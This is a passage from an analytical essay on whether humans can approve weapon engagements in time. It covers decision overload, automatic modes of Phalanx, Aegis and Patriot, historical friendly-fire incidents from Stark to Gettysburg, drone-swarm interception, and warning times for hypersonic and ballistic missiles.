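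Hill and Gerras expect something similar in a war with masses of sensors and autonomous weapons. Decisions would pile up because they would arrive faster than officers could make them. Each late decision would rest on older information and delay others that depend on it. To keep up, officers would approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the AI proposes, or change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. People would still formally control the system, but it would have lost speed, and the officers would no longer be exercising the judgment that justified including them.

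Suppose a request for a decision arrives every 8 seconds and an officer needs 10 seconds for each. After an hour, 450 requests have arrived and the officer has decided 360 of them. The remaining 90 would take 15 minutes to clear, so a new request would wait that long before the officer reached it. A second officer would clear the queue, but Hill and Gerras argue that help will be hard to find when everyone is overloaded.

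Some of the experiments support them too. Hua and colleagues' participants did worse with the aid than the aid would have done alone, because they overruled it when it was right and often followed it when it was wrong. *Human automation performance under time pressure* describes people who, given enough time, tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it did. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid. Defenders of human approval therefore can't assume that a person and a machine together will do better than the machine alone.

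But these experiments use tasks with known answers and aids of known accuracy. In a new war, an enemy may use decoys that are new to the software, and nobody will know how accurate it still is. Human approval is partly a safeguard against such failures, though the results on wrong advice suggest it is a weak one unless the person has another way to check the software's advice.

Time pressure does not always make people give up their own judgment. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice, even with only 7 or 10 seconds to look. In a simulated missile-strike planning task run by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people under time pressure used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Neither experiment reproduces the hours of overload that Hill and Gerras describe, and their essay includes no experiment showing that officers would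 secretly change a system's settings.

The essay's main military example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The essay quotes a user who spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that rate, 48 targets take only 16 minutes, and in an eight-hour shift the same person could have spent ten minutes on each. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the practice to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. If they are right, the example shows how an organisation can turn human approval into a formality without a deadline forcing it to.

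Approving in bundles is also less damaging when a force plans for it. A commander who authorizes actions in advance has had time to consider what could go wrong, while an officer who improvises by approving fifty recommendations at once may not know what is in them. The essay makes a good case against pretending that someone checks every shot, but accepting it does not require removing people from the decision altogether.

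The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* defends a narrower position, covering only decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive. It favours human decisions in most other defence work. Two other members of the War College faculty, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, warn of the opposite danger in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, that machines may rush people into decisions that work tactically but are disastrous strategically.

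Which danger is greater depends largely on who controls how fast decisions arrive. A ship's crew cannot slow the missiles coming at it, but a staff that generates its own list of targets can usually add targets more slowly, or assign more people to check them, before it gives up checking.

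## Shooting down missiles, shells and aircraft in the last seconds

A tank crew can have even less time than a ship's crew. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres per second hits a tank 150 metres away in half a second. Even in the fastest of the driver studies, people took longer than that just to start steering or braking, so nobody in the tank could approve a shot at the grenade in time.

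Other last-second defences allow more time. The table assumes round-number speeds and distances, and ignores air resistance.

| Threat | Distance when the clock starts | Speed | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 150 m | 300 m/s | 0.5 s |
| Sea-skimming missile within reach of a ship's gun | 1.5 km | 300 m/s | 5 s |
| Rocket on a flat path | 3.5 km | 400 m/s | 9 s |
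| Mortar shell on a high arc | 3.5 km | 200 m/s at launch | 35 s |
| Fighter jet flying towards a missile battery | 25 km | 250 m/s | 100 s |

### Tanks and bases

Trophy and Iron Fist are Israeli active protection systems, which shoot down weapons just before they hit a vehicle. Radars on the vehicle detect the incoming weapon, and a computer works out whether it will hit. If so, the system responds without any decision from the crew. Trophy fires a tight burst of metal projectiles at the weapon, while Iron Fist launches a small explosive interceptor. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch the system on and how far away soldiers on foot must stay to avoid injury from the blast or fragments.

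Guns that protect bases against shells work in a similar way. A radar plots the shell's arc, a computer predicts where it will land, and the gun fires only if the shell threatens the protected area. But a mortar shell stays in the air much longer than a grenade. If the radar needs 5 seconds to plot the arc and the gun opens fire 8 seconds before impact, an operator could use the remaining 22 seconds of the shell's 35-second flight to check that no friendly helicopter is in the line of fire. A rocket on a flat path leaves no time for this check, so a base that faces both threats needs an automatic mode for rockets and a way to keep helicopters out of the gun's path.

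### What the automatic modes do

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects heading for the ship, tracks one, fires, follows its bullets to correct its aim, and then looks for the next target. In manual mode it only tracks the target and sounds an alarm, and a person must fire, according to an official in the Associated Press article *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The crew chooses the mode, turns the ship to give the gun a clear view, and can order it to hold fire.

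Automatic mode is hard to avoid when a missile is 5 seconds away, but it has caused accidents. In 1991, a Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and hit the battleship Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, and the plane's crew ejected.

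Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, links a long-range radar to computers and missiles. Before a fight, the crew enters rules that combine features such as a contact's speed, height, course and distance. Depending on the mode, Aegis recommends a shot, prepares a shot and waits for approval, or fires at any contact that fits the rules unless someone stops it.

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, has two modes, according to a CNAS (2017) report by a psychologist who worked on the system. An operator approves each shot in semi-automatic mode but can only stop a shot in automatic mode. Commanders choose the areas to protect and the criteria for classifying a contact as a missile or an aircraft.

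### Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The official inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with redactions, reconstructed the attack minute by minute:

- **21:03** The jet is 43 nautical miles (80 km) away. A sailor asks permission to warn the pilot by radio, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence answers, "No, wait".
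- **21:05** The jet turns towards Stark. Nobody in the control room notices.
- **21:07** The officer notices the turn at about the time the jet fires its first missile. The crew tries to call the captain but cannot reach him.
- **21:08** The jet fires its second missile. The crew sends two radio warnings and arms the chaff launchers, which takes 45 seconds.
- **21:09** The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later.

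Stark never fired a weapon. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew had only a few seconds to act after a lookout saw the missile, and that they were switching Phalanx from manual to automatic (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). Investigators found that the gun was on stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and had not returned.

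The few seconds Brindel described began with the lookout's report, but the jet had turned towards Stark about four minutes before the first missile hit. Brindel had known since about 20:45 that an Iraqi aircraft was flying a ship-attack profile in his direction. A person had enough time to authorize a defence.

Automatic mode alone might not have saved Stark. The missiles came from ahead and to the left, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The gun had also intermittently failed one of its tests. Still, the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that investigators concluded the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. The crew could have manned the gun, turned the ship and chosen automatic mode while the jet was still far away.

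### Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on Stark, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement emphasising that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he made that decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

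Aegis tracked the airliner correctly and showed it climbing. But a sailor reported several times that it was descending and speeding up, and the officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking his console. The large screens Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time. The crew had also received a military identification code that seemed to come from an Iranian F-14 fighter. The operator had not moved the identification device's search area along with the airliner, so the code may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield the airliner had just left.

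Doctors who interviewed the crew suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the sailor to misread the data. *The Vicennes incident* discusses another possibility, that the crew confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with another aircraft's.

The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. The contact was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and Crowe thought the crew would have treated any unidentified aircraft as a possible attacker. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the pilot probably never heard those warnings because he was likely listening to air traffic control on other frequencies.

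More time alone would probably not have saved the airliner. Rogers's adviser wanted to fire when it was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited until it was about 9 miles away. At the speed Crowe gives, 5 to 6 miles a minute, waiting gave the crew roughly two more minutes, and nobody used them to check the altitude. Crowe wanted the Navy to examine the idea of a display that shows the word "ascending" next to the contact, which would have taken a second to read.

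It is harder to say what an automatic mode would have done. It would have used the correct altitude, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, a task Crowe called "a matter for human judgment". If its rules had been to fire at any approaching contact the crew had labelled hostile, it could have shot down the airliner sooner.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. SpaceNews reported that a battery also locked on to an American F-16 between the two shootdowns. Attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the invasion, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

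The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Parts of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the battery was operating without a link to other units. FlightGlobal calls this "autonomous mode", but the term does not imply that the battery fired automatically. FlightGlobal reports that newly trained operators fired at the jet from 25 km away in what they believed was self-defence.

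The jet's identification system had failed. Energy Daily's report on the British inquiry says the battery could still have recognised the jet by a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry also blamed the generic criteria that Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. These did not take into account that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, which made such an attack unlikely.

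A wrong classification can also make a crew think it has less time. An anti-radiation missile flying at 800 metres per second covers 25 km in 31 seconds, while a jet flying at 250 metres per second takes 100 seconds. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

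Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) course suggest why a crew might fire anyway. They compare the thousands of deaths that could result from not launching with the fewer than ten that could result from shooting down a friendly aircraft. With 1,000 deaths from not launching and 10 from a mistaken launch, the formula for weighing delay against a mistake gives a threshold of about 1 percent, so even a very doubtful contact would justify firing.

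Those numbers may fit a ballistic missile aimed at a city, but an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery. If firing wrongly kills two airmen and firing too late kills ten soldiers, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. With no Iraqi aircraft in the air, the probability of a real attack was surely much lower.

After the loss of the F/A-18, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* in the newsletter Trench Art. This added a human check, but the Tornado's case shows that such a check is weak when the crew relies on the same wrong classification. Loading the codes and connecting the battery to other units would have given the operators independent evidence.

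The Pentagon's Defense Science Board called the problem behind these incidents "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it (Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

### The Red Sea and Gettysburg, 2023–2024

By December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in just over a year, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Public figures for the crews' reaction times are rough. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire had left sailors "just seconds to make decisions", and Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander, put the time at potentially less than 20 seconds (Forces News). Neither source specifies when that time begins. In January 2024, CNN reported that the destroyer Gravely had used its Phalanx to stop a cruise missile about a mile away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would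 have hit the ship about 5 seconds later.

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

Several systems that could have identified the jets were working badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg's identification equipment failed intermittently and that the sailors on watch did not know this. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the ship fired.

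Aegis has a safeguard that should have prevented this mistake. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically sends an encrypted identification query before any missile shot and blocks the shot if the target gives a friendly reply. Eyer, who wrote before the Navy released its investigation, believes that software faults held up some of these replies inside the ship's computers. He also writes that one operator recognised a jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and that this message also got stuck. Reporting it aloud might have prevented the shot.

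The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions, and published accounts do not give the captain's decision time in seconds. But investigators found that sailors across the carrier group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and also blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025).

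About a minute passed between the two shots. Someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. A quick way for anyone who recognises a friendly aircraft to halt the firing could have helped, even if the first shot came too soon to stop.

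Better identification would probably have prevented both shots. The Navy found the identification fault on other ships too, and a senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Gettysburg had also operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so its crew had little practice tracking the group's aircraft. Requiring human approval to fire would not have changed the result, because the captain made that decision.

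### Projectiles and crewed aircraft

Automatic fire is easier to justify against a projectile than against a crewed aircraft. A mistaken shot at a shell usually wastes only ammunition, and projectiles tend to leave less time to respond. Some are also easy to recognise, since airliners don't follow the flight path of a mortar shell.

But an order to fire automatically only at missiles does not protect aircraft that the system mistakes for missiles. The Tornado and the jets that Gettysburg fired at were both mistaken for missiles. The order is safest against missiles whose speed or path no aircraft could match. It is much riskier against subsonic cruise missiles, which fly about as fast as a jet, but their slower speed also leaves more time for a human check, as in the earlier ship example.

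Human approval does not eliminate identification errors either. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter may have mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es while responding to Iranian drones, according to reports that US Central Command had not confirmed at the time (AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*).

A weapon's range limits the damage a wrong classification can do. Trophy can only hit something that is about to strike the vehicle, so an airliner is never at risk. Phalanx can hit an aircraft only within a mile or two of the ship. Patriot and Aegis missiles can destroy aircraft tens of kilometres away, where the crew often has a minute or more to check. A commander can therefore allow automatic fire close to the ship or battery and require approval farther out, except against targets too fast to be aircraft.

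## Drone swarms and attacks meant to overwhelm a defence

A defence that easily shoots down one drone may fail against a hundred, even if a person would have plenty of time to decide about each one on its own. A saturation attack works by exceeding any one of the defence's limits. Radars can track only so many objects at once, and a weapon system can attack only as many targets at once as it has engagement channels. The defence can also run out of interceptors, or its operators may fall behind.

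Radio congestion can limit how many drones a defence can fight at once. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, the American soldiers Bower and Martire (2026) describe a Ukrainian course on interceptor drones, small aircraft that destroy other drones in the air. They found that only about six to eight interceptors could fly in one area before radio congestion became a serious problem. A base with fifty interceptors and fifty pilots might therefore fight only eight drones at a time.

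### A hundred drones in a hundred seconds

Suppose 100 small drones fly towards a base at 50 metres per second, and the base first detects them 5 km away. They arrive in 100 seconds, which is plenty of time for a person to decide about one drone. But an operator who spends 10 seconds on each drone can approve shots at only 10. Ten operators could approve shots at all 100. One operator could also approve the whole group in a single 10-second decision, which would leave 90 seconds for shooting.

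Limits on its weapons may prevent the base from acting on all those approvals. Suppose the base relies on interceptor drones, eight of which can fly at once, and each takes 30 seconds to reach its target. An interceptor must then take off within the first 70 seconds to arrive in time. Suppose also that 60 percent of the interceptors hit, roughly in line with the mission success rate of over 60 percent reported by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026).

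| Who approves | Drones approved in 100 s | Interceptors that arrive in time | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, drone by drone | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Eight operators, drone by drone | 80 | 24 | 14 |
| One operator, whole group at once | 100 | 24 | 14 |

Group approval more than triples a single operator's hits, but eight operators who check every drone get just as many. If each interceptor has its own pilot, the base already has those eight people. With either method, about 86 drones still get through, so the base needs more engagement channels or a different weapon.

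One possible defence against a swarm is a weapon that hits many drones together. In an August 2025 test, an American microwave system called Leonidas disabled 49 small drones at once, according to The Cipher Brief. Approving targets one by one makes little sense for a beam that disables everything in its path. However, the weapon has a very short range and can damage the defender's own electronics.

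Better sensors may also matter more than faster approval. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulates a defence in which software assigns interceptors to attackers without waiting for a person. The defence neutralised 99.9 percent of the attackers with perfect sensors, but 85.6 percent with sensors that could miss drones or misjudge their positions. The simulation assumes that the defenders fly faster than the attackers, which is no longer always true.

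As drones get faster, defenders run short of time rather than operators. *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Russia's newest jet-powered drone may reach 1,000 km/h. At that speed it would cover the same 5 km in 18 seconds, which would give even ten operators time for only one decision each.

### A mass of drones or a true swarm

The experts in The Cipher Brief use "swarm" only for three or more drones that coordinate their actions autonomously, though people often use the word for any large group of drones. In a mass attack, each drone follows its own route or pilot, and the attack gets its strength from numbers.

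Many experimental swarms use the boids algorithm, which the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each member follows three rules, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*: stay close to the others, avoid hitting them and match their speed. These rules produce a flock, but a military swarm must also divide up its targets. In US Air Force trials in 2021, four bombs dropped together communicated to determine which would hit which target.

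A human decision stays valid longer against drones on fixed routes, which will still be heading for the same place ten minutes later, than against a swarm that can respond to what the defence does. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that a swarm might discover air defences and send some drones to draw their fire, opening a gap for the others. The defenders would then have to reassign their weapons during the attack, with less time than they had for the first plan.

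The large raids of 2025 and 2026 were mostly mass attacks. The documented swarms are much smaller. The Cipher Brief cites a 2025 report that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time.

Some Russian drones fall between the two. International Policy Digest describes groups of Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia also builds, sharing information over a radio network. If defenders shoot one down, the others rebuild the network. Operators can also change a drone's target in flight. Sharing data does not necessarily mean that the drones choose targets among themselves.

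Ukraine's government-backed technology hub Brave1 is working on interceptors that coordinate with one another and on ways for one operator to control several at once. Single-operator control is closer to use, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*.

### Nine hours from Iran

In June 2025, Iran launched more than 100 drones, including Shaheds, at Israel, 1,700 km away. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) gives the propeller-driven Shahed's speed as about 185 km/h. At that speed, the flight takes about nine hours. A government that detects the launch has time to decide whether to defend and who may fire at what, to send up fighters, and to clear airliners from the area. Fighter jets, Israel's Iron Dome system and an American destroyer shot at the drones, which could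 not change course in response. Scientific American gives no interception rate for the raid.

A member of a Ukrainian gun crew told the Kyiv Independent that the crew has five or six seconds to find, aim at and destroy a low-flying Shahed. Radar could give the crew roughly 19 minutes' warning. A radar 20 metres up could detect a drone flying at 100 metres from about 60 km away over flat ground, according to the radar-horizon formula used earlier for ships. The drone would still be in range for only a few seconds, but the crew could already have the gun pointed the right way and permission to fire.

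Jet-powered Shaheds shorten both the flight and the time gun crews have to react. The Kyiv Independent gives speeds of 500 to 600 km/h for the recent models, so a 300 km flight takes about half an hour, which is still long enough for a person to order the defence. Faster drones have cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

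### Minutes or seconds from a parked truck

Operation Spiderweb gave the Russian defenders far less warning. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian airfields. Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, puts the trucks within 5 to 10 km of the bases. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* cites Russian reports of launches from fuel stations and lay-bys just outside the airfields. At an assumed 20 metres per second, a drone would fly 10 km in a little over 8 minutes and 500 metres in 25 seconds.

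The Security Service of Ukraine says the drones destroyed 41 aircraft. Scientific American reports that even by conservative counts, at least a dozen bombers were lost.

The attack did not require a swarm. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own operator, according to the trade site C-UAS Hub. Janes reports that the drones' control software could send data to distant pilots over mobile phone networks. Ukraine had months to plan the attack, while the defenders had to respond within minutes or less.

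Asking a distant headquarters for permission to fire would probably have taken longer than the shortest flights. But letting a machine fire by itself would have achieved little unless the airfield had a short-range weapon and a sensor that could detect small drones. CSIS writes that the short flights let the drones bypass Russia's larger air-defence systems before these could react.

An airfield's guards can respond faster if they are authorized in advance to shoot at any small drone over the runways, provided that friendly drones stay away. Many bases may lack such authorization. The lack of clear rules of engagement across nearly 500 American military installations emerged as a major concern in a March 2025 US war game with participants from 30 agencies, according to The Cipher Brief.

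### How many drones get through

Russia launched 2,500 drones at Ukraine in a single week in May 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia launched nearly 7,500 that month and that Ukrainian interception rates peaked at around 95 percent. Ukraine also launches large raids. Russia reported 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in November (ABC News, *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks*, 2026).

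Interception rates were similar in the Gulf after the US-Israeli attack on Iran. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that the United Arab Emirates detected 209 Iranian drones on the first day, 28 February 2026, and intercepted 195. By about 10 March it had intercepted 1,385 of 1,475, or 94 percent, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026). The other 90 fell inside the country.

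These figures come from the governments under attack, and the totals do not show whether a raid saturated the defence. If 1,336 drones arrived evenly over eight hours, one would appear somewhere in Russia every 22 seconds. Saturation depends on how many drones reach the same place within a few minutes. Decoys count towards that number because each one can use up an operator's time and an interceptor. In a June 2025 raid on Ukraine, 280 of the 440 drones were Shaheds, and the rest included decoys (Janes (2025)).

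Jet-powered drones get through more often than other drones. A third evaded interception in October 2026 (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of jet-powered drones and neutralised 91 percent of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The gap may partly reflect how the drones were counted, since "neutralised" can include drones that jamming sent off course.

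Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, sees these speeds as a reason to automate. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026), he says that a delay of "several dozen seconds" may make interception impossible. A drone flying at 600 km/h covers 5 km in 30 seconds. An interceptor with a top speed of 450 km/h cannot catch it from behind, so the interceptor has to take off early enough to meet the drone as it approaches.

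Human approval may not be the cause of the lower interception rate. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, tells Euromaidan Press that the interceptors' guidance, tracking and final homing all reach technical limits at these speeds. Saienko wants radars that detect drones sooner and software that classifies them automatically. Both would save time and still let a person decide whether to attack.

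### What the operator still does

Flying an interceptor by hand takes far more of a person's time than approving its target. Bower and Martire describe crews of two, a pilot and a navigator who directs the pilot to the target. Nearly half of the trainees failed the initial flying test, so new crews are hard to find. Training flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes. At 10 minutes per interception, stopping 100 drones in an hour would take 17 crews, even if every attempt succeeded.

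Software can take over much of this work. With the Litavr interceptor, the operator confirms a target by sight, usually from up to 2 km away, and presses a button marked "Intercept". The drone then flies to the target by itself, though the operator can still control its thrust or detonate it (*LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* (2026)). An interceptor flying at 340 km/h needs about 46 seconds to close a 2 km gap behind a propeller-driven Shahed, so the operator has time to approve the attack and to intervene if something looks wrong.

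In June 2026, Ukraine announced a system that automates 95 percent of the interception process, from launch to destruction. The operator still selects the target and orders the attack, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*. If that takes 10 seconds per drone, one person could approve attacks on 100 drones in about 17 minutes. Most of the time saved comes from automating the flight. Removing the approval too would save only a few more seconds per drone.

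Two months before that announcement, Bower and Martire called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality" because it needs costly radars, cameras and unreliable AI. The ministry says its system has worked in combat in the Kharkiv region, which weakens the operational objection, but the economic objection remains unanswered because the ministry gives no price.

Ukraine also eases the shortage of pilots by letting them fly interceptors from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine introduces remote control of interceptor drones from thousands of kilometres away* (2026). Pilots in a quiet region could help one under attack. Remote control also makes the defence more dependent on communications. Restrictions on American satellite services exposed this weakness in autumn 2026, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves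 drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

A gun crew with six seconds to fire needs permission beforehand, even though a person still aims the gun. A jammer affects everything in an area, so whoever switches it on approves its use against everything there. Ukrainian operators have sent Shaheds into empty fields by transmitting false satellite-navigation signals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Shahed drones now dive like missiles*. The same signals can mislead friendly drones and civilian aircraft.

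### Approving one drone, a group or a period

Approving each attack separately gives friendly and civilian aircraft the most protection, if the operator has enough time and useful evidence to check each target. Suppose a group of 100 radar contacts includes one friendly helicopter. If the operator checks every contact and has a 90 percent chance of recognising the helicopter, it faces a 10 percent risk of attack. Approving the whole group without checking each contact makes an attack on the helicopter almost certain, unless the system excludes it automatically.

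When a commander approves fire for a set period, the approval also covers aircraft that have not yet appeared. Suppose one friendly aircraft enters the area every hour and the system mistakes 1 percent of them for drones. The risk of at least one such mistake is about 0.03 percent during a two-minute approval and about 11 percent during a twelve-hour one. A commander can therefore reduce the danger by approving fire only while a raid is under way.

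An order to attack only contacts flying slower than 250 km/h would also help, because it would cover propeller-driven Shaheds and exclude fighters and airliners at their normal speeds. It would not protect helicopters, light aircraft or other slow drones. Bower and Martire warn that identifying friendly forces is difficult where several units' defences overlap. The speed limit does not work against jet-powered Shaheds, because they fly at 500 to 600 km/h, as crewed jets also can.

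Crewed aircraft and drones can arrive together, as they did when Kuwaiti fire brought down three American F-15Es in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. According to Binnie, Iranian airmen have since claimed that they caused the confusion by flying two crewed F-5 fighters into the area. Permission to shoot at anything entering the area that morning would also have allowed fire on the F-15Es.

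The choice of weapon affects how many attacks a commander can safely approve at once. An interceptor drone with a camera gives the operator a close look at the target and a chance to call off the attack, while a long-range missile may give neither. A commander facing a large raid could therefore approve interceptor drones against a whole group of targets, with an operator watching the video, and still require a separate decision for each missile.

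## Hypersonic and ballistic missiles

The warhead of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies more than twenty times as fast as the slower sea-skimming missile in the ship example, yet people defending against it may have ten minutes to decide, while the ship's crew had 43 seconds. They have more time because the warhead arcs so high above the Earth that radar can detect it from thousands of kilometres away.

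### Speed, height and warning

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles are that fast too, but the word usually refers to weapons that can manoeuvre at such speeds in the atmosphere. A ballistic missile burns its rocket motors for a few minutes and then coasts through space on an arc. A hypersonic glide vehicle starts on a similar rocket, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. A hypersonic cruise missile has an air-breathing engine, so it stays in the atmosphere for the whole flight.

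The table compares their flights, using round numbers for the speeds and heights of the glide vehicle and the cruise missile. The warning comes from a radar beside the target, 20 metres above the ground. The calculation assumes that the radar can detect anything above its horizon, and ignores the time a missile spends speeding up and slowing down.

| Missile | Distance | Speed | Height | Flight time | Radar warning |
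|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | 10,000 km | 7 km/s after boost | up to 1,300 km | 35 min | 11 min |
| Shorter-range ballistic missile | 2,000 km | 4 km/s after boost | up to 460 km | 12 min | 10 min |
| Glide vehicle | 2,000 km | 3 km/s | 40 km | 11 min | under 5 min |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 2,000 km | 2 km/s | 25 km | 17 min | under 6 min |

The cruise missile is the slowest and takes five minutes longer than the ballistic missile to cover the same distance, but it flies so low that the radar gives little more than half as much warning of it. Satellites that tracked the glide vehicle from the start of its glide could add about six minutes of warning, which is more than the radar provides.

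Satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket within a minute of launch. Defenders may therefore learn quickly that a glide vehicle is coming, then lose track of it once the rocket burns out. A cruise missile launched from an aircraft may give them no such warning.

Commanders also need to know where the missile is going. Gravity determines a ballistic warhead's path through space, so a computer can predict where it will land. If a glide vehicle is 1,500 km from a coast and can turn up to 20 degrees either way, it could hit any point along 1,100 km of that coast. Commanders there could use the early minutes to clear airliners from the area and approve shots in advance, but they would not yet know which battery had to fire.

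### Midcourse, glide and terminal interception

Defenders can try to hit a ballistic missile while its motors burn (boost phase), while its warhead coasts through space (midcourse phase) or after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere (terminal phase). For a glide vehicle, a long glide replaces the midcourse phase.

The midcourse phase gives a human the most time to decide. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean ICBMs, puts this phase at 20 to 30 minutes. If it lasts 25 minutes, tracking takes 5 and the interceptor flies for 10, a human has 10 minutes to decide. Under the earlier assumptions, that is enough time to get approval from any three of five people. Waiting to see whether one interceptor hits before firing another could use up most of that time.

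However, more time may not help people tell a warhead from a decoy, because in space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) describes this problem as unsolved after decades of work. A large attack would also require more decisions than a few people could make one by one.

In the glide phase, the time a human has to decide depends on how far away the defence wants to hit the vehicle. Suppose the radar in the table needs 20 seconds to track it, and the interceptor starts beside the radar and averages 1.5 km per second. To hit the vehicle 150 km away, a human would have almost two minutes to decide. To hit it 300 km away, the interceptor would have to take off before the radar detected the vehicle. If satellites tracked the vehicle from 1,500 km away, a human would have three minutes to decide on the 300 km intercept.

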